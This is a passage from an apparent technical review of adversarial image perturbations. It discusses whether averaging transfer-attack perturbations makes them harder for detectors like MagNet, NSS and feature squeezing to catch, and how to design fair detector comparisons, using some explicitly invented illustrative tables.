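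Roth and colleagues found the opposite for weak perturbations, where their detection rate rose with the budget. The classifier's accuracy fell as the budget rose, so many of the weakest perturbations had probably not changed the label and left little to detect. The two results are consistent if detection is hardest for images that don't reach the decision boundary and for those that go far beyond it.

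The evidence slightly favours the first argument, because its doubtful step is merely untested, while the linear approximation and the transfer results both count against the second argument. But the R&P comparison suggests that any gain in stability is modest. Deciding between the two arguments would require measuring M and its average change under noise for single and averaged perturbations of the same pictures, on a target the attacker had not used.

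### Images that fail to fool the target

Both arguments have to account for transferred perturbations that leave the image's correct label unchanged. If averaging makes the region flatter, an image that keeps its label should respond to noise much like a clean one, and the test will usually not flag it. If averaging leaves images near the boundary, some that keep their label will lie just on the correct side of it. Noise could push these across, so a test that counts any change of label would flag more of them.

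Averaging also usually increases the number of images that fool the target, so even a weaker test could flag more images overall. The table combines DIM's average success rates with invented detection rates for 1,000 adversarial images.

| Perturbation | Images that fool the target | Flagged among those (%) | Flagged among the rest (%) | Flagged overall (%) | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
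| Single | 257 | 90 | 10 | 31 | 26 |
| Average, more stable | 373 | 80 | 10 | 36 | 75 |
| Average, less stable | 373 | 95 | 15 | 45 | 19 |

The overall detection rate rises in both cases, but the number of successful attacks that go undetected almost triples in one and falls in the other. Reporting only the overall rate could make a detector look better on averages when it actually misses more successful attacks.

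Some detectors can flag an altered image even when the attack fails to fool the classifier. On handwritten digits with a budget of 4, the student-teacher detector had a partial AUC of 0.200, the maximum, although the classifier still labelled more than 99% of the altered digits correctly. The detector did poorly on ImageNet, which suggests that this depends on the images being simple enough for slight changes to stand out.

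## Fair comparison of detectors on averaged and ordinary perturbations

No published study appears to have run a detector on averaged perturbations. A first attempt could easily mislead, because most detectors do worse on fainter perturbations, averaged or not. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, tested five detectors on CIFAR-10. One of them, NSS, which looks for unnatural pixel statistics, had an AUC of 0.84 against PGD with an L2 limit of 1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) and 0.68 with a limit of 0.5. The attack fooled the classifier about equally often at both limits. Averaging ten DIM sessions shrinks the perturbation to about 56% of its size, so a similar drop in detection would be weak evidence that averaging itself makes perturbations harder to detect.

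### Matching size and success

An averaged perturbation is harder to detect at equal strength if a detector with a fixed threshold flags it less often than a single session's perturbation scaled to the same L2 norm on the same picture. For example, if the average has an L2 norm of 2,500 and the session's perturbation has one of 4,500, multiplying the latter by about 0.56 makes the norms equal. This factor differs from picture to picture. The ten sessions also differ from one another, so the fairest baseline is the mean detection rate over all ten scaled perturbations.

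An average of ten images contains tenths of a brightness level, which ordinary image files cannot store. A detector given these values might recognise averages by their fractions alone, so the experimenter should round every image to whole levels before testing.

A third set of images should carry random noise with the same L2 norm, to show whether the detector responds to attacks or to any altered pixels. A simple way to make this noise is to shuffle the average's values among the pixels, which keeps the sizes of the changes but destroys their pattern. *A Few Large Shifts* includes a noise test, restricted to images that kept their label. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the detector flagged 4.8% of images with noise of up to 4 levels and 4.5% at 8 levels, close to the rate for clean images, but 17.5% at 32 levels. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017)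 counts alarms on random noise as false positives and lists them alongside the detection rate and mean L2 norm for each attack.

Strength can also be measured by how often an attack succeeds. *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (2021) adjusts the L2 limit for each classifier until the attack succeeds about 95% of the time before comparing detectors. Transferred perturbations rarely succeed that often, but the experimenter can weaken the average instead. DIM averages fool their targets 37.3% of the time and single perturbations 25.7%, so scaling the averages down until they also reach 25.7% would make the success rates equal. Even if an average is as easy to detect as a single perturbation of the same size, it could still help the attacker, because it can be smaller and succeed as often.

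Each detection rate should therefore be reported with the attack's success rate against the protected model. Xu and colleagues score failed attacks separately from successful ones, and note that catching failures is useful because it can reveal an attack early. But detection rates for successful attacks alone can mislead, because averaged and single perturbations succeed on different pictures. If the averaged perturbations' extra successes only barely fool the model, they could change the detection rate even if averaging made no difference to detection on the other pictures. Reporting the rate for pictures on which both versions succeed, as well as the rate for all pictures, addresses this problem.

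A fair comparison needs many images. If both versions fool the target on 150 of 1,000 images, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A test on 1,000 images, the number Yang and colleagues used, could therefore miss a small effect.

### Varying the sessions and the training data

Varying the number of sessions also tests whether size explains the results. With DIM's estimated session correlation, the typical change per pixel value is 11.5 levels for one session, 9.0 for two, 7.2 for five, 6.4 for ten and 6.0 for twenty. If only size matters, detection should fall quickly at first and hardly at all after ten sessions. A steep fall between ten and twenty would have to have another cause.

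Detectors that learn from adversarial images need testing in two versions, one trained only on ordinary perturbations and one also trained on averaged perturbations. If only the second version detects averaged perturbations, the first missed them because they were unfamiliar, not because they are inherently hard to detect. Granese and colleagues trained three such detectors on PGD examples with a budget of 8 and tested them on many kinds of attack. All three did much worse than their original papers reported.

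The choice of protected models also matters because averaging sometimes weakens an attack on a transformer. Wang and colleagues tested transfer attacks on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. They found that some newer attacks did no better than established ones when all were tested under the same settings, and they suspect the original comparisons were unfair. Tests of detectors on averaged perturbations could use these settings too, which would make the results easier to compare with published transfer results.

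### What each result would mean

The table shows invented detection rates, in percent, for a detector with a false positive rate of 5%. The scaled perturbation, the average and the noise all have the same L2 norm.

| Single, full strength | Single, scaled down | Average | Random noise | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 70 | 5 | The average is harder to detect only because it is fainter |
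| 90 | 70 | 50 | 5 | Averaging also hides the attack in some other way |
| 90 | 70 | 85 | 5 | Averaging keeps most of what the detector responds to |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 5 | Size makes no difference in this range |
| 90 | 70 | 70 | 65 | The detector responds mainly to altered pixels of any kind |

A detector that examines the classifier's response could catch more averaged perturbations than scaled-down ones simply because more of the averaged ones fool the classifier. Comparing detection rates only on pictures where both kinds fool it would show whether this is the reason. If the averaged perturbations are still easier to detect on those pictures, the detector is probably responding to the part of the perturbation that the sessions share.

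If averaged perturbations are harder to detect than scaled-down ordinary ones, the reason will depend on the detector. A detector that looks for noise in the image may miss them because they contain less fine detail relative to their size. A detector that adds noise and measures how the class scores change may miss them because the wrong label is more stable. Measuring the spectrum and label stability for both kinds of perturbation would help separate these explanations.

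The same controls work for batch tests, which can compare a batch of averaged perturbations with a batch of scaled-down ones made from the same pictures. Zhou and colleagues found that the power of these tests can fall steeply as the perturbation budget shrinks, so the perturbations in the two batches also need to match in size.

### Counting every miss

Granese and colleagues argue that testing detectors on one attack at a time overstates how well they work. Their framework, MEAD, creates several adversarial versions of each picture, with the same kind of limit on the size of the perturbation, and discards those that fail to fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for a picture only if it flags every remaining version.

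Most attacks raise the cross-entropy loss. MEAD adds versions that raise three other quantities, including Gini impurity, which measures how uncertain the classifier is. For attacks that limit the total size of the pixel changes (the L1 norm), feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.93 against the cross-entropy attacks alone and 0.75 under MEAD. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have to flag 25% of clean images in the first case and 65% under MEAD. KD-BU checks whether an image's internal features are typical and how certain the classifier is. Its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.37 for attacks with an L-infinity limit.

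Some of the other detectors lost less. NSS lost at most 5.3 percentage points. MagNet, which reconstructs the image and measures the error, lost at most 2.2 points, but it was already performing close to chance on two of the three main groups of attacks.

Part of the fall in AUC comes from using only the lowest score among each image's adversarial versions. If a detector gave every image an independent random score, the lowest score among k adversarial versions would exceed a clean image's score with probability 1/(k + 1). The AUC would be 0.5 for one version but only 0.2 for four. Granese and colleagues call KD-BU worse than a random detector in most settings, but under their rule random guessing scores below 0.5 whenever there is more than one adversarial version.

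Feature squeezing's AUC fell mainly because of the Gini attacks. Against those alone it was 0.74, so requiring the detector to catch the other versions as well made little difference. Gini attacks move an image towards the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain. This supports the suspicion that feature squeezing would miss averaged perturbations that only narrowly fool the target.

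MEAD's rule suits a defender who must catch every attack, but it could make a comparison with averages unfair. Suppose a detector catches each of ten single perturbations 90% of the time, independently, and their average 80% of the time. It catches all ten for only 35% of pictures. Treating the ten as one set would therefore make the average look easier to detect, although the detector misses it twice as often as it misses each single perturbation.

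The rule is fairer if the experimenter starts with a set of ordinary attacks and adds the average. As a control, the experimenter adds another ordinary session instead. If the average lowers the score by more than the extra session does, the average evades the detector on pictures where the ordinary attacks don't.

Granese and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which detector is in use. Attackers who optimise against a known detector have often defeated it, as Aldahdooh and colleagues note in their review.

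### Similar image-quality scores, different detection

If image-quality scores could predict detection, a defender could use them to group similar attacks and test only one from each group. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli hoped to make this possible in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, a 2024 conference paper. They ran 12 attacks with various settings, producing 222 sets of adversarial images from the same 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. They described each perturbation with 12 measures, including four norms and several image-quality scores, and ran MagNet and feature squeezing with false positive rates of about 2%.

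A clustering program first grouped the images by these measures. It tended to put images from the one-step sign method, its iterative version and PGD together, but their detection rates differed widely. MagNet caught 6% of the one-step images, 63% of the iterative ones and 99% of the PGD ones. Feature squeezing caught 4%, 65% and 100%.

These rates are weak evidence about perturbations of equal strength, because the attacks had different budgets. The one-step attack's budgets went up to about 3 brightness levels, the iterative attack's up to about 26, and PGD's higher. Many of the one-step images also fell into other clusters.

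In a second, more direct test of detection, Puccetti and colleagues trained a program on images from one attack to predict from the 12 measures whether a detector would flag an image, then tested it on images from another attack. They scored the predictions with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. On the smaller of two classifiers, only 8 of the 132 pairings scored 0.3 or more. The best scores, 0.70 and 0.64, came from two closely related attacks that use only the classifier's labels, with each attack serving once for training and once for testing.

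Even a good match on one classifier might not hold on another. Training on the iterative sign method predicted detection of the one-step method with a score of 0.60 on the larger classifier, but only 0.12 on the smaller one. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that leaving attacks out of a test is risky.

Some of the scores are low simply because the detectors flagged practically every PGD image on the smaller classifier, so a program trained on those images had no misses to learn from. Several other attacks had the opposite problem, with detection rates below 10%. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer how detectable averaged perturbations are from their better PSNR and SSIM. Panebianco and colleagues likewise measure evading a detector separately from evading a human viewer.

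The prediction test could be adapted to averages. A program could learn to predict detection from the size and quality scores of single perturbations at many budgets, and then predict it for averages from the same attack. If it consistently predicted more detections than the detector made, averaging would be making perturbations harder to detect in a way that those scores don't measure.

### Fixing the false positive rate

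Xu and colleagues set their threshold using only clean images, so that the detector flags no more than 5% of them. A comparison that includes averaged perturbations should do the same, then apply that threshold unchanged to every kind of perturbation and measure the false positive rate again on new clean images. Granese and colleagues also report the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of adversarial images. This rate is useful for ranking detectors, but a defender can't set a threshold this way without knowing what the attacks look like.

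*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) passes on earlier advice to report true and false positive rates together. The false positive rate can also change the size of the apparent effect. In the idealised detector that knows a perturbation's pattern, suppose the scores of single perturbations are 3 standard deviations above those of clean images, and the scores of DIM averages are 1.68 above. The detector would then catch these shares:

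| False positive rate (%) | Single perturbations caught (%) | Averages caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 51 |
| 1 | 75 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 2 |

The single and averaged perturbations differ only in size, but at a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches nearly twice as many single perturbations as averaged ones. At a rate of 0.01%, it catches more than eleven times as many.

When adversarial inputs are rare, the false positive rate also determines whether a drop in detection matters in practice. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of adversarial inputs with a false positive rate of 1% raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million inputs. If averaging the perturbations cut the true alarms to 60, someone checking every alarm would hardly notice. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and the same drop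 would matter much more.

Measuring a very low false positive rate takes far more clean images than most studies use. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% could easily flag from 4 to 17 of 1,000 clean images by chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, an experimenter would need to test about 30,000 independent clean images with no false alarms.
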